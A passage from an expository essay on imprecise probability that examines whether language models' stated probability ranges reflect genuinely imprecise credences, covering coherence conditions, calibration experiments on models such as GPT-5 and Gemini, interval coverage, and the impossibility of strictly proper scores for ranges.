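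The other two conditions require the ranges to be as tight as their joint implications. Suppose a model says that A has a probability of 0.30 to 0.60 and B a probability of 0.60 to 0.80, and no other answer is possible. The lower probabilities add up to 0.90 and the upper ones to 1.40, so nobody can make the model lose for certain. But if B has at least 0.60, A can have at most 0.40, and if A has at least 0.30, B can have at most 0.70:

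| Answer | Range the model states | Limit set by the other answer | Range the statements imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 to 0.60 | at most 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 to 0.80 | at most 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

The lower probabilities stay at 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B because the upper probabilities imply only weaker bounds. B's upper probability of 0.80 implies that A has at least 0.20, and A's upper probability of 0.60 implies that B has at least 0.40. Theorists call this kind of tightening "natural extension". *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) states the requirement in terms of the set of probability functions that respect all the bounds. A lower probability is coherent if some function in that set reaches it. No function that respects the model's bounds gives A its stated upper probability of 0.60.

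The software enforces only part of these conditions, so it would accept the loose ranges for A and B. Yang and colleagues state both halves of the condition on the sums but check only that the lower probabilities add up to at most 1, explaining that their score for a whole question doesn't depend on the upper probabilities. A reply that gave A 0.20 to 0.30 and B 0.40 to 0.50 would therefore pass, even though it exposes the model to a sure loss.

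A loose reply can't be an accurate report of a credal set, because in any set of probability functions the largest value for A is 1 minus the smallest value for B. It could still be a careless report of one, just as a person might state two sensible ranges without comparing them. Coherent replies are weak evidence that a model has credences. With two answers, a model can get a coherent range for B by subtracting each end of A's range from 1, whether or not it has credences. A researcher would learn more by leaving the rule out of the prompt and counting how often the ranges are coherent without it, especially for questions with four or five answers.

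### One score from many ranges

The score for a whole question simplifies a measure called maximum mean imprecision, which *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) introduced. In the version used here, it is the largest width that any event has, where an event is any set of answers, such as "A or C". Ten answers have 1,024 such sets, so Yang and colleagues use an upper limit that is easier to compute:

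$$\max_S\left(\overline{P}(S)-\underline{P}(S)\right)\le 1-\sum_i l_i$$

The limit follows from two facts. First, the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the width of the event's range is 1 minus the sum of the two lower probabilities. Second, the lower probability of an event is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers in it. The event and its opposite together contain every answer, so the width can't exceed 1 minus the sum of all the answers' lower probabilities.

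For the example with A and B, the limit is 1 − (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.10, which is the width of both ranges after tightening. But when the software scores A alone, it uses the stated range, which has a width of 0.30. The measured imprecision is therefore three times as large, because the model's stated range for A doesn't reflect what its statement about B implied.

With three or more answers, the limit can hide large differences. Suppose one model gives each of three answers a range of 0.2 to 0.4 and another gives each a range of 0.2 to 0.6. Both sets of ranges are coherent. The largest width of any event is 0.2 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, but both score 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 because the score doesn't use upper probabilities. A model could get the same score by stating one cautious number per answer.

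The score can also count ordinary probability as imprecision. Suppose a model has exact credences of 0.5 in Ledger, 0.3 in Nicholson and 0.2 in someone missing from the list. It reports ranges of 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.3, and its score is 0.2, although none of its credences is imprecise. Yang and colleagues have a variant that avoids this problem by asking the model to rate how possible each answer is from 0 to 1, including "none of the above". The ratings needn't add up to any particular total. The score is the second-highest rating divided by the highest, so ratings of 1.0 for Ledger, 0.4 for Nicholson and 0.2 for anyone else give 0.4.

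*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out that a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, doesn't determine a unique measure of uncertainty, since different summaries capture different aspects of it. So it matters which summary an experiment used. In the tests on letter puzzles and wrong answers below, the prompt for ranges produced the width of the range for one answer, so the upper probabilities mattered there.

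### Letter puzzles

Yang and colleagues designed a task in which they could vary the noise separately from the amount the model had to learn. The model sees pairs of letter strings that follow a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new string. In the experiments, the rule rotates the alphabet by 13 places (APPLE becomes NCCYR) and then applies a cyclic shift of one. Finally, each letter of the output becomes lower case with probability *p*. More examples help the model work out the rule but not predict which letters will change case. The researchers ignored case when they marked the answers.

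They used GPT-5 mini and ran each condition 25 times, with five sets of examples and five random seeds. In one experiment they kept the number of examples at 80 and raised *p* from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The model's plain uncertainty, meaning 1 minus its stated confidence, rose roughly in line with the noise, while its ranges stayed about as wide as before. In the other experiment they held *p* at 0.25 and increased the number of examples. The ranges narrowed as the model's error rate fell, but its plain uncertainty stayed high.

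This is the best evidence in the paper that a stated range contains information that a single stated confidence doesn't. The ranges varied with how much the model had been able to learn, which is what should affect an imprecise credence. If the model had just given wider ranges whenever it was less confident, they would have widened with the noise, and they didn't.

The comparison may be unfair to plain stated confidence. With a four-letter string and noise of 0.25, the chance that all four letters stay in capitals is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. If the model treated matching case as part of a correct answer, it should have been no more than 32 percent confident in that answer, even if it had identified the rule perfectly. Its uncertainty would then look excessive only because the researchers did not require the case to match.

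The experiment also doesn't distinguish an imprecise credence from a precise one that the model expects to revise. After five examples, an agent with a credence of exactly 0.7 in its answer might report "0.5 to 0.9" because it expects a few more examples to change that credence. After 80 examples, it expects little change and reports a narrow range. Random changes of case wouldn't affect this range much if the agent can still work out the rule.

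A verbal habit might also produce the narrowing, since a prompt with 80 examples resembles situations in which people speak precisely. The researchers could test this by repeating one pair of strings 80 times, which would keep the prompt as long but provide no more evidence than a single pair. There is some reason to doubt that longer prompts automatically narrow ranges. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), which concerns forecasts of experimental results, fuller context widened the models' average interval from 0.062 to 0.075, with no clear change in how often the interval contained the true value. Those were intervals for quantities, however, and a model may treat them differently from probability ranges.

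Yang and colleagues also built ranges by taking the lowest and highest of the probabilities that GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano each gave for an answer. The width of this range was much better than the average probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the width measures disagreement among the models, which can easily arise even if each model has precise credences.

### Spotting wrong answers

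The tests on real questions used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 200 questions from each of three sets and five repeats. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions. MAQA and AmbigQA have open questions, some with several right answers, but the researchers kept only those with one right answer for the main comparison.

They used AUROC to measure how well each method detected wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the five repeats for four methods. In "Best of four guesses", the model names four answers with a probability for each, and the researcher uses only the top one. "Spread of five runs" is the gap between the lowest and highest single probabilities the model gives in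 five runs.

| Model and questions | Plain stated confidence | Best of four guesses | Width of stated range | Spread of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 ± 0.019 | 0.873 ± 0.014 | 0.862 ± 0.008 | 0.880 ± 0.012 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 ± 0.019 | 0.767 ± 0.009 | 0.771 ± 0.006 | 0.775 ± 0.007 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 ± 0.014 | 0.767 ± 0.014 | 0.771 ± 0.004 | 0.793 ± 0.013 |
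| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 ± 0.022 | 0.765 ± 0.023 | 0.786 ± 0.029 | 0.747 ± 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 ± 0.026 | 0.703 ± 0.029 | 0.730 ± 0.009 | 0.698 ± 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 ± 0.021 | 0.670 ± 0.009 | 0.713 ± 0.019 | 0.598 ± 0.047 |

On GPT-5, ranges did no better than plain stated confidence, with differences of 0.003, 0.013 and −0.004, all smaller than the standard deviation for stated confidence. On Gemini, ranges did better by 0.053, 0.041 and 0.044, about 1.6 to 2.4 times that standard deviation. Averaging across both models obscures this difference, and ranges had the best average rank of the ten methods that Yang and colleagues compared, at 2.33 against 4.17 for plain stated confidence.

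The standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty. By the usual formula, an AUROC of 0.75 from 100 right and 100 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.034. Standard deviations as low as 0.004 would be very surprising if each repeat had drawn new questions, so they probably reflect only the randomness in the model's replies. A different set of 200 questions could shift every figure in the table by several hundredths, although the methods' scores would tend to shift in the same direction.

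Gemini's improvement is still large enough to need an explanation, but some possible explanations don't involve imprecise credence. The prompt for ranges makes the model consider several answers, and so does the prompt for four guesses, which gained 0.033 on MMLU-Pro, well over half of what the ranges gained there. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the general method of asking for any number of guesses with a probability for each. Considering several answers can't fully explain the improvement, because four guesses gained almost nothing on AmbigQA. Ranges may also help because two numbers allow finer distinctions than one. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models from several families state confidence in discrete steps and that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual one from 0 to 100. If a model gives "95 percent" for most of its answers, those answers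 can't be ranked, but answers with ranges of "90 to 98" and "80 to 99" can be.

Even a large improvement would show only that the width is useful for detecting errors. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model has a precise credence *c* in each of its answers and gives a range centred on *c* with a width of 1 − *c*. It gives "85 to 95" for a credence of 90 percent, "55 to 85" for 70 percent and "25 to 75" for 50 percent. Ranking the answers from narrowest to widest range gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest credence, so the widths detect errors as well as the single numbers would, although all the credences are precise. To show that width adds information, a researcher would have to compare answers whose ranges have the same midpoint and see whether the wider ranges go with more errors. The published comparison has no row for the midpoint.

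Similarly, the last column of the table shows that the spread of GPT-5's single numbers over five runs detected errors slightly better than its ranges did on all three sets of questions. Yang and colleagues treat the runs as distinct beliefs, but the spread could equally come from the random sampling of digits. Either way, a researcher can detect GPT-5's errors just as well without asking it for a range.

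Yang and colleagues also compared their scores with an outside standard, which estimates the right distribution of answers to a question from how often each answer occurs with the question in a large body of text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's own distribution was from this one. Among the methods they plotted, their range-based score correlated most strongly with this divergence. But the divergence measures error, and an agent with exact credences can still be wrong. If the right distribution is 50/50 and an agent has exact credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.74 bits, even though the agent's credences have no width.

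The researchers' best method for separating ambiguous questions from clear ones asked the model for betting prices that had to add up to exactly $1, rather than for ranges. When questions were ambiguous and the model might also lack knowledge, they multiplied the score from these prices by a range-based score. The product detected wrong answers better than the methods they compared it with.

### The answer that the model picks

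If a model had imprecise credences, its choices might follow one of the rules that theorists have proposed for agents with credal sets. An agent following the maximin rule picks the answer with the highest lower probability, while one following the maximax rule picks the answer with the highest upper probability. Yang and colleagues tested both on AmbigQA, along with a rule that picks the answer with the highest single probability and a rule that averages probabilities over several clarified versions of the question. The model's own answers matched the maximin rule most often.

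The rules usually pick the same answer, so a match says little unless the researcher looks at the questions on which they differ. With two possible answers and coherent ranges, maximin and maximax can never differ. If A's range runs from *l* to *u*, B's runs from 1 − *u* to 1 − *l*, and A has both the higher lower probability and the higher upper probability whenever *l* + *u* is more than 1. With three answers they can differ:

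| Answer | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |

Maximin picks A, while maximax and the midpoint both pick B. A model that consistently chose A in cases like this would be avoiding the less certain option, which is hard to explain if its credences are just the midpoints.

How the researchers obtained the probabilities may also have favoured maximin. The rule that averages over clarified questions uses probabilities from a different procedure, which may explain its poorer match. Maximin and maximax use the same ranges, but the prompt and the software control only the lower probabilities. If the model gives the upper ones less carefully, maximax will match its answers less often for that reason alone.

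### A defence of requested ranges

Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. They assume that what a model says about its uncertainty is approximately rational, and they admit that nobody can fully verify this. They also assume that the model understands the prompt. A model that doesn't recognize the alternative answers can't show that a question is ambiguous. Most of their tests involve answering questions, and they have yet to try translation and summarization.

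They could fairly answer the complaint that their prompt supplies the concept of a range by noting that people need the same help. Theorists developed these methods to elicit the judgments of human experts, and few experts would volunteer a lower probability unless someone explained what it was. An interviewer who explains the idea doesn't decide how wide the expert's range will be. Similarly, they prompt the model for two numbers without specifying whether the numbers should be 5 or 50 points apart. If the range then narrows as the model learns a rule, and doesn't change with noise irrelevant to the rule, it is reasonable to conclude that its width reflects something about what the model has learned.

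That reply is convincing, but it supports a weaker claim than that models have imprecise credences. Yang and colleagues describe what they measure as "uncertainty about uncertainty", which an agent with a precise credence can also have. The model isn't asked whether any single number would be arbitrary, which was Levi's test for imprecision, so it could follow the prompt perfectly by reporting doubts about an exact number.

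A researcher also can't rely on incentives to get an honest range. The usual scoring rules reward truthful reports of precise forecasts, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) points out that they are inadequate when a forecaster's belief is a set of probabilities.

### Whether the width survives a new wording

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of these experiments or tested whether the width of a stated range stays the same when the wording changes. Most other studies that request ranges ask for a range of values for an unknown number, not a range of probabilities. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), for example, assumes that a model has one probability distribution over the unknown number and that its interval comes from that distribution. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) lists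 prompting for lower and upper probabilities among the existing approaches, but its own method uses specially built classifiers.

There is more evidence about single numbers. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 100 questions and requested a confidence between 0 and 1 in two ways. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence, and the other told it to give a confidence score with its answer. The two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the request more, replacing "probability" with "confidence" and the scale from 0 to 1 with percentages or a scale from 0 to 10. It reports that the robustness of stated confidence was low, although larger models gave more stable numbers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that a chat model is more confident in its own answer than in the same answer when the prompt attributes it to the user.

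A model that gives stable single probabilities may still give ranges with unstable widths. Suppose each end of a range has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The resulting error has a standard deviation of about 7 points in the width, which is the difference between the ends, and about 3.5 points in the midpoint, which is their average. Suppose also that, across many questions, the true midpoints have a standard deviation of 25 points and the true widths only 5. If a researcher asks every question in two wordings, the expected correlation between the two sets of midpoints is 625/(625 + 12.5), or 0.98. For the widths it is 25/(25 + 50), or 0.33. The model would then look much less consistent about how imprecise its credences are than about how likely things are. The problem would be smaller if both ends tended to move together from one wording to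 the next, which a researcher could check only by collecting both ends under each wording.

*XU-RS* (2026) shows what a proper test might look like, although it concerns models with a different design. A random-set model assigns probability to sets of answers as well as to single ones. Suppose it gives 0.3 to "A", 0.6 to "B" and 0.1 to "A or B". Because the last 0.1 isn't divided between A and B, A's range is 0.3 to 0.4 and B's is 0.6 to 0.7, the same as in the tightened example above.

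Before explaining such a model's widths, the researchers require it to pass several tests. In at least 90 percent of pairs, the width for the chosen answer must be smaller when the prompt contains a result that settles the question. Changing an irrelevant detail may alter the width by no more than 0.02 on average. Reordering the answer options must leave the probabilities for each answer nearly the same. The model must pass separately on familiar wordings and on wordings it hasn't seen before.

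These tests would carry over to prompted ranges with one change. *XU-RS* can also compare a model's widths with prescribed ones, and requires an average error of at most 0.05, because the researchers decide the right widths. Nobody knows the right width for the restaurant, but the 200-ball version of Lyon's urn would supply one.

A researcher could also change the format of the question. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for a single probability and then for its confidence in that probability, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with a precise credence that it expects to revise can answer both parts easily, but an agent that thinks any single number would be arbitrary has no good answer to the first. The prompt still requires a number, with the base rate as a fallback if the model can't produce one. If a model's wide ranges went with low confidence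 in its single probabilities, the ranges would be measuring something that also shows up in the other format, though it could still be doubt about a precise credence.

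## Checking reported ranges against the facts

A model could give the same range under every wording and still be badly wrong. Researchers can check accuracy most easily for quantity intervals, such as a range for Bolivia's population, because the true number either falls inside the interval or doesn't. They usually measure coverage, the share of a model's intervals that contain the true value. If a model gives 1,000 intervals at 90 percent confidence, about 900 should contain the true value. If only 600 do, the model is overconfident.

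Coverage alone is easy to game. A model that gave nine intervals from zero to a trillion and a tenth from 1 to 2 would get close to 90 percent without estimating anything. The statistician Robert Winkler proposed a score in 1972 that also penalizes width. For an interval from *L* to *U*, a true value *y* and a confidence level of 1 − *α*, it is:

$$S=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,\,0)$$

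Lower scores are better. At 90 percent confidence, *α* is 0.1, and the score is the interval's width plus 20 points for each unit by which the truth lies outside it. An interval of 30 to 60 scores 30 if the truth is 50, and 30 + 20 × 10 = 230 if the truth is 70.

Because of the multiplier of 20, an agent with a precise distribution expects its best score if it honestly reports its 5th and 95th percentiles. If the agent raises *L* by a tiny amount, the range narrows by that amount, but the penalty for missing grows by 20 times as much whenever the truth lies below *L*. These two effects balance on average when the truth has a 1 in 20 chance of lying below *L*, and the same reasoning applies to *U*. Statisticians call a score proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

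### Intervals that miss too often

The Stanford paper *LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers are powers of ten (10¹³ in this case), and the model must end its reply with two whole numbers, the exponents at the ends of its interval. The researchers used 500 questions to adjust the intervals and another 500 for testing. They asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for 90, 95, 99 and 99.8 percent intervals.

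On average, the 99 percent intervals contained the truth only about 65 percent of the time. Coverage also hardly changed with the level that the researchers requested, as the figures for GPT-4o-mini show:

| Requested level | Coverage of the stated intervals | Coverage of intervals built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 63 percent | 85 percent |
| 95 percent | 59 percent | 89 percent |
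| 99 percent | 64 percent | 90 percent |

For the last column, the researchers asked for a single whole number and collected the model's most probable answers until their probabilities added up to the requested level. The model's token probabilities reflected its errors better than its stated intervals did.

Ordinary overconfidence would not produce such flat coverage. Suppose an agent's distribution is a bell curve that is too narrow, so that its 90 percent intervals cover the truth 63 percent of the time. Its 99 percent intervals would be 1.57 times as wide and would cover the truth about 84 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 99 percent intervals covered it 64 percent of the time.

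One explanation is that the model picks endpoints that sound reasonable, largely regardless of the confidence level. Another is that many of its estimates were so far off that somewhat wider intervals didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at 99 percent was about 238. At that level, each power of ten between the interval and the true value adds 200 points, and 36 percent of the intervals missed. The average miss was therefore at most 3.3 powers of ten, and probably not much less, because the interval's width makes up only the rest of the score. A few very large misses may dominate that average, but an interval that is off by a factor of a thousand would have to be much wider to contain the true value. The average width at each level could separate the two explanations, which coverage can't do.

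The researchers offer a third explanation, which they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has inferred one distribution for the answer, but each response draws on only a slice of it as if that slice were the whole. The slice is randomly positioned and contains a fixed fraction *β* of the probability. If *β* is 0.65 and the full distribution is accurate, a 90 percent interval should contain the true answer 0.9 × 0.65, or about 59 percent, of the time, and a 99 percent interval about 64 percent. With 500 questions, each measured coverage has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so GPT-4o-mini's figures fit these predictions fairly well.

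The tunnel is an assumption, but researchers could test one of its consequences. If they asked for a 90 percent interval many times, the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends would match the same percentiles of the full distribution, whatever the value of *β*. On this account, a model's intervals vary from run to run even though it has one precise distribution. The slices are also distributions, but each has a definite chance of coming up, so they don't form a credal set.

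The researchers corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a statistical method. For each question with a known answer, they measured how far the truth lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if it lay inside. With 500 questions and a target of 99 percent, the method takes the 496th smallest distance and extends both ends of every new interval by that amount. This brought all three models close to the requested coverage and reduced their average interval score at 99 percent from about 293 to 119.

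The correction works for any starting intervals if the new questions resemble the old ones. Even a program that always answered "1 to 10" would reach 99 percent coverage once corrected. So good corrected coverage is no evidence about what the model believes, though it is useful to someone who needs reliable intervals.

### Newer models and more reasoning

Larger models have the same problem. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for an estimate and a 95 percent interval on 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs. One question was what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers computed the answers from raw data so that the models could not recall a published figure. Nine of the models reason before they answer: three versions of GPT-5, three Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini 3 models and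 DeepSeek-Reasoner.

The 95 percent intervals contained the true value 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The rate was 42.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The intervals were too narrow and often in the wrong place. On the American health questions, the models' median estimate was 18 percent, while the true median was 40.3 percent.

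Hobor and colleagues ran the reasoning models at low, medium and high effort. More effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly change coverage. Part of the widening may be due to a change in which questions the models answered. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 89 percent of the questions because it reached its 2,000-token limit while still reasoning, but at high effort it answered them all.

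An agent whose doubt about a precise estimate fades as it thinks would give narrower intervals at high effort, but these models gave wider ones. This is only weak evidence that the models are not such agents, since careful thought can also uncover reasons for doubt.

In any case, the extra width was far too small. Hobor and colleagues applied a conformal correction that scales with each interval's width and report that the intervals had to expand two to five times. However, the corrected interval in their formula extends two to five original widths on each side of the model's estimate, so it is four to ten times as wide as the original.

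*Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) reports similar results for models estimating sidewalk width from photographs, including Gemini 3 Flash. Their 90 percent intervals contained the measured width in 36.8 to 45.5 percent of images. The sidewalk was narrower than the whole interval in at least half of the images and wider in fewer than 8 percent, so the models mostly overestimated. The narrowest quarter of the intervals, averaging less than half a metre across, missed the measured width 77 to 90 percent of the time, so a narrow interval did not show that the model could judge that sidewalk unusually well.

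### One distribution is enough

None of these results shows whether a model has a credal set, because an agent needs only one distribution to give an interval. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a probe, a small program that researchers train to read a network's internal values. From those values, the probe predicted the percentiles of the numbers the model would produce over many samples. The predicted intervals matched the model's own samples well. A model can thus have a single distribution with a definite spread, whether or not that distribution is accurate.

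An agent with a credal set could also answer the question about Bolivia. Suppose one function in its set puts 5 percent of its probability below 11 million and 5 percent above 13 million, and another does the same at 12 and 14 million. A cautious agent asked for a 90 percent interval might answer "11 to 14 million". If both functions are bell curves, each gives that range a probability of about 95 percent. If either function were accurate, the agent's intervals would cover the truth more often than it claimed. Language models' intervals cover the truth less often than claimed, but that doesn't show that their beliefs are precise, because every function in a credal set can be wrong, just as a single distribution can.

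This distinction is easy to blur. Konek's *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023) describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States collected intervals for case numbers and deaths from modelling teams. The Hub's assessors treated the ends of each interval as lower and upper forecasts and judged them by the interval score. But a team with a precise distribution did best by reporting its percentiles, so the width of its interval came from the spread of that one distribution.

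Interval widths can still be evidence for or against the verbal-habit explanation. If an agent's distribution is a bell curve, its 99 percent interval is about 3.8 times as wide as its 50 percent interval. An agent with a credal set should also give wider intervals at higher confidence levels. If a model gave nearly the same endpoints at both levels, its intervals would not reflect what the percentages mean, as we would expect if they came from habit. FermiEval's flat coverage suggests such a habit, although large errors or a perception tunnel could also have produced it.

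### Ranges for a single event

A probability range for one event has no true value to contain. The restaurant will either survive, which corresponds to a probability of 1, or close, which corresponds to 0. Both lie outside "30 to 60 percent", so the range would always miss if judged like an interval for a quantity.

Researchers can instead collect many claims to which a model gives that range and count how many come true. If 45 of 100 restaurants survive, the result fits the range. It also fits an exact credence of 0.45 for every restaurant, or a model that could have identified 50 restaurants with a 30 percent chance and 50 with a 60 percent chance but didn't. A range of 0 to 100 percent would fit any result. The check can show that a range is wrong, but it can't show that its width is right.

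The interval score, where lower is better, doesn't help either. Suppose an agent has an exact credence of 0.45 that the restaurant will survive and reports "0.3 to 0.6" at the 90 percent level. Its score is 0.3 + 20 × 0.4 = 8.3 if the restaurant survives and 0.3 + 20 × 0.3 = 6.3 if it closes, so its expected score is 7.2. If it reports "0 to 1", it scores 1 either way. Any agent with a credence between 0.05 and 0.95 would get its best expected score by reporting that uninformative range.

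### Why no score rewards every honest range

A score for single probabilities is easy to find. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. It is strictly proper, so an agent with a credence of 0.45 expects its lowest penalty if it says 0.45. One might hope to score a range in a similar way, for example by averaging the Brier scores of its two ends:

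| Report | Penalty if the restaurant survives | Penalty if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.225 |

The single number has the lower penalty in both cases, by 0.0225, so an agent whose credence really runs from 0.3 to 0.6 would score better by reporting the single number. If the researcher subtracts 0.0225 from the penalty for ranges of this width, the two reports score the same, and the agent has no reason to prefer the honest one. Subtracting 0.03 makes the range score better in both cases, so an agent with an exact credence of 0.45 would pretend to be imprecise.

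A better formula would not solve the problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. The table suggests why. Any report about one event has two possible penalties, one for each outcome. If the penalties for a range are better than exact forecasters can get by reporting honestly, some of them will report the range instead. Otherwise, some single number does at least as well as the range in both outcomes.

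Singh and colleagues trace a related result to indecision. They assume that an agent with a credal set prefers one report to another only if that report is expected to score at least as well under every function in the set. An agent whose credence in survival runs from 0 to 1 has every possible probability in its set, including 0.45. Its honest report, "0 to 1", is therefore best only if it is expected to score at least as well as "0.45" under the function that assigns 0.45. But an agent with an exact credence of 0.45 must expect to score at least as well by saying "0.45" as by saying "0 to 1". The same holds for every other number, and only a score that treats all reports alike meets these requirements. Such a score is proper, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest.

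The result also matters to philosophers who think that accuracy is what makes a credence rational. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly generalized version to argue that James Joyce can't keep both this view and his view that credences should often be imprecise.

### Ways around the result

Singh and colleagues respond by adding a decision-maker who will use the forecast. The decision-maker tells the forecaster beforehand how they will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging over it or preparing for the worst case, and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. The forecaster can then use the same rule to compare its possible reports, which ends its indecision. But if the decision-maker averages, "0.3 to 0.6" and "0.45" lead to the same decision and the same payment.

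The decision-maker can close this gap by announcing only the odds of each rule in advance and drawing the rule at random after the report. Suppose software picks a random point in the reported range and gives it a Brier score. If it picks the point a third of the way up, an agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6 judges its options by the probability a third of the way up its own range, which is 0.4, so it wants the software to use 0.4 too. Only the report "0.3 to 0.6" makes the two numbers match for every possible draw.

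This scheme rewards honest ranges only if the agent lets the draw decide which of its functions to use. An agent that judged every draw by its midpoint would report 0.45. A researcher who tried the scheme on a language model would have to explain the rule in the prompt and could not be sure that the model had followed it.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, avoid asking for a range. They apply an ordinary strictly proper score and consider which single forecasts an agent with a credal set would find acceptable. The answer depends on how the agent makes decisions:

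| What the agent accepts | What its forecasts reveal |
|---|---|
| Any forecast that is best according to some function in its set | The exact set |
| Any forecast that no rival beats according to every function | The set with any gaps filled in |
| The forecast with the best worst-case expected score | One number |

If the credal set contained only 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the first kind of agent would accept only those two forecasts, and the second would also accept everything between them. But a researcher who runs a language model repeatedly sees one forecast at a time and can't easily tell a set of acceptable forecasts from random variation in the digits.

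A sharper test can be based on the cautious agent in the last row. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.5 guarantees a penalty of 0.25, and an agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6 would choose it. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper score under which the forecast that guarantees a fixed penalty is about 0.577, and the same agent would switch to that. An agent with an exact credence would give the same number under both scores. If a model understood the scores and moved its forecast in this way, the shift would be hard to explain without some imprecision, although the change in instructions might also have caused it.

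Konek does not require one score to suit everyone. He represents an agent's beliefs by the gambles the agent endorses and counts two kinds of mistake: endorsing a gamble that loses and failing to endorse one that pays. If the two count equally, an agent with exact probabilities expects its own beliefs to score best. A score that penalises the first mistake more heavily can favour caution. Konek aims to find, for any coherent set of beliefs, a score under which no alternative is sure to do better, but he says the paper only partly achieves this.

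The weights can make a precise credence look imprecise. Suppose bad endorsements count double, and an agent has an exact credence of 0.45 in the restaurant's survival. It should then endorse paying at most 0.45/(0.45 + 2 × 0.55), or about $0.29, for a bet that returns $1 if the restaurant survives. By the same reasoning, it should endorse selling the bet only at about $0.62 or more. Its endorsements would look like those of an agent with a credence of 29 to 62 percent.

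### Rewards for honest ranges in training

Developers could train a model to give better intervals for quantities by rewarding low interval scores on questions with known answers. For claims, they can use the Brier score to reward single probabilities. Other features of a belief are harder to reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that no scoring rule of this kind exists for the mode, the most likely value in a distribution.

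Training also works differently from paying a forecaster. The schemes above assume that a forecaster already has a credal set and chooses the report that looks best given that set. Training makes replies more likely when they score well against what happened. Suppose a model can't tell 1,000 restaurants apart, 450 of them survive, and the developer uses the random-point version of the Brier score. If the model answers "0.45" every time, its average penalty is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475. If it answers "0.3 to 0.6", the penalty is 0.255, because the random point is usually some distance from 0.45. Training would therefore push the model towards the single number, even under a score that gives an imprecise forecaster a reason to be honest.

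If the developer used Konek's double weight for bad endorsements, the best answer for the same restaurants would be about 29 to 62 percent. The width would come from the weight, so a different weight would produce a different range.

A developer could also reward ranges that match the evidence in the prompt. For the 200-ball version of Lyon's urn, the model would get full marks for "30 to 60 percent" and lose marks for anything wider or narrower. The model might learn to describe incomplete evidence accurately, which would help the person asking about the restaurant. But it could do so without having an imprecise credence, so a researcher would still have to find out whether the model acts on the ranges it reports, for instance when it prices a bet.

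## Buying and selling prices for a bet

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the restaurant is still open in three years and nothing if it has closed. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's probability for an event with their fair price for such a ticket, the one price at which they would be willing to buy or sell it. An agent with a credence of 0.45 that the restaurant will survive has a fair price of 45 cents. Its fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the restaurant closes should then be 55 cents. If it were 50 cents, a trader could buy both tickets from the agent for 95 cents and be certain to collect $1.

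Peter Walley's theory allows an agent to have no fair price. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) explains that the theory uses two prices instead. The lower probability is the highest price at which the agent will buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which it will sell. At prices in between, the agent may be undecided.

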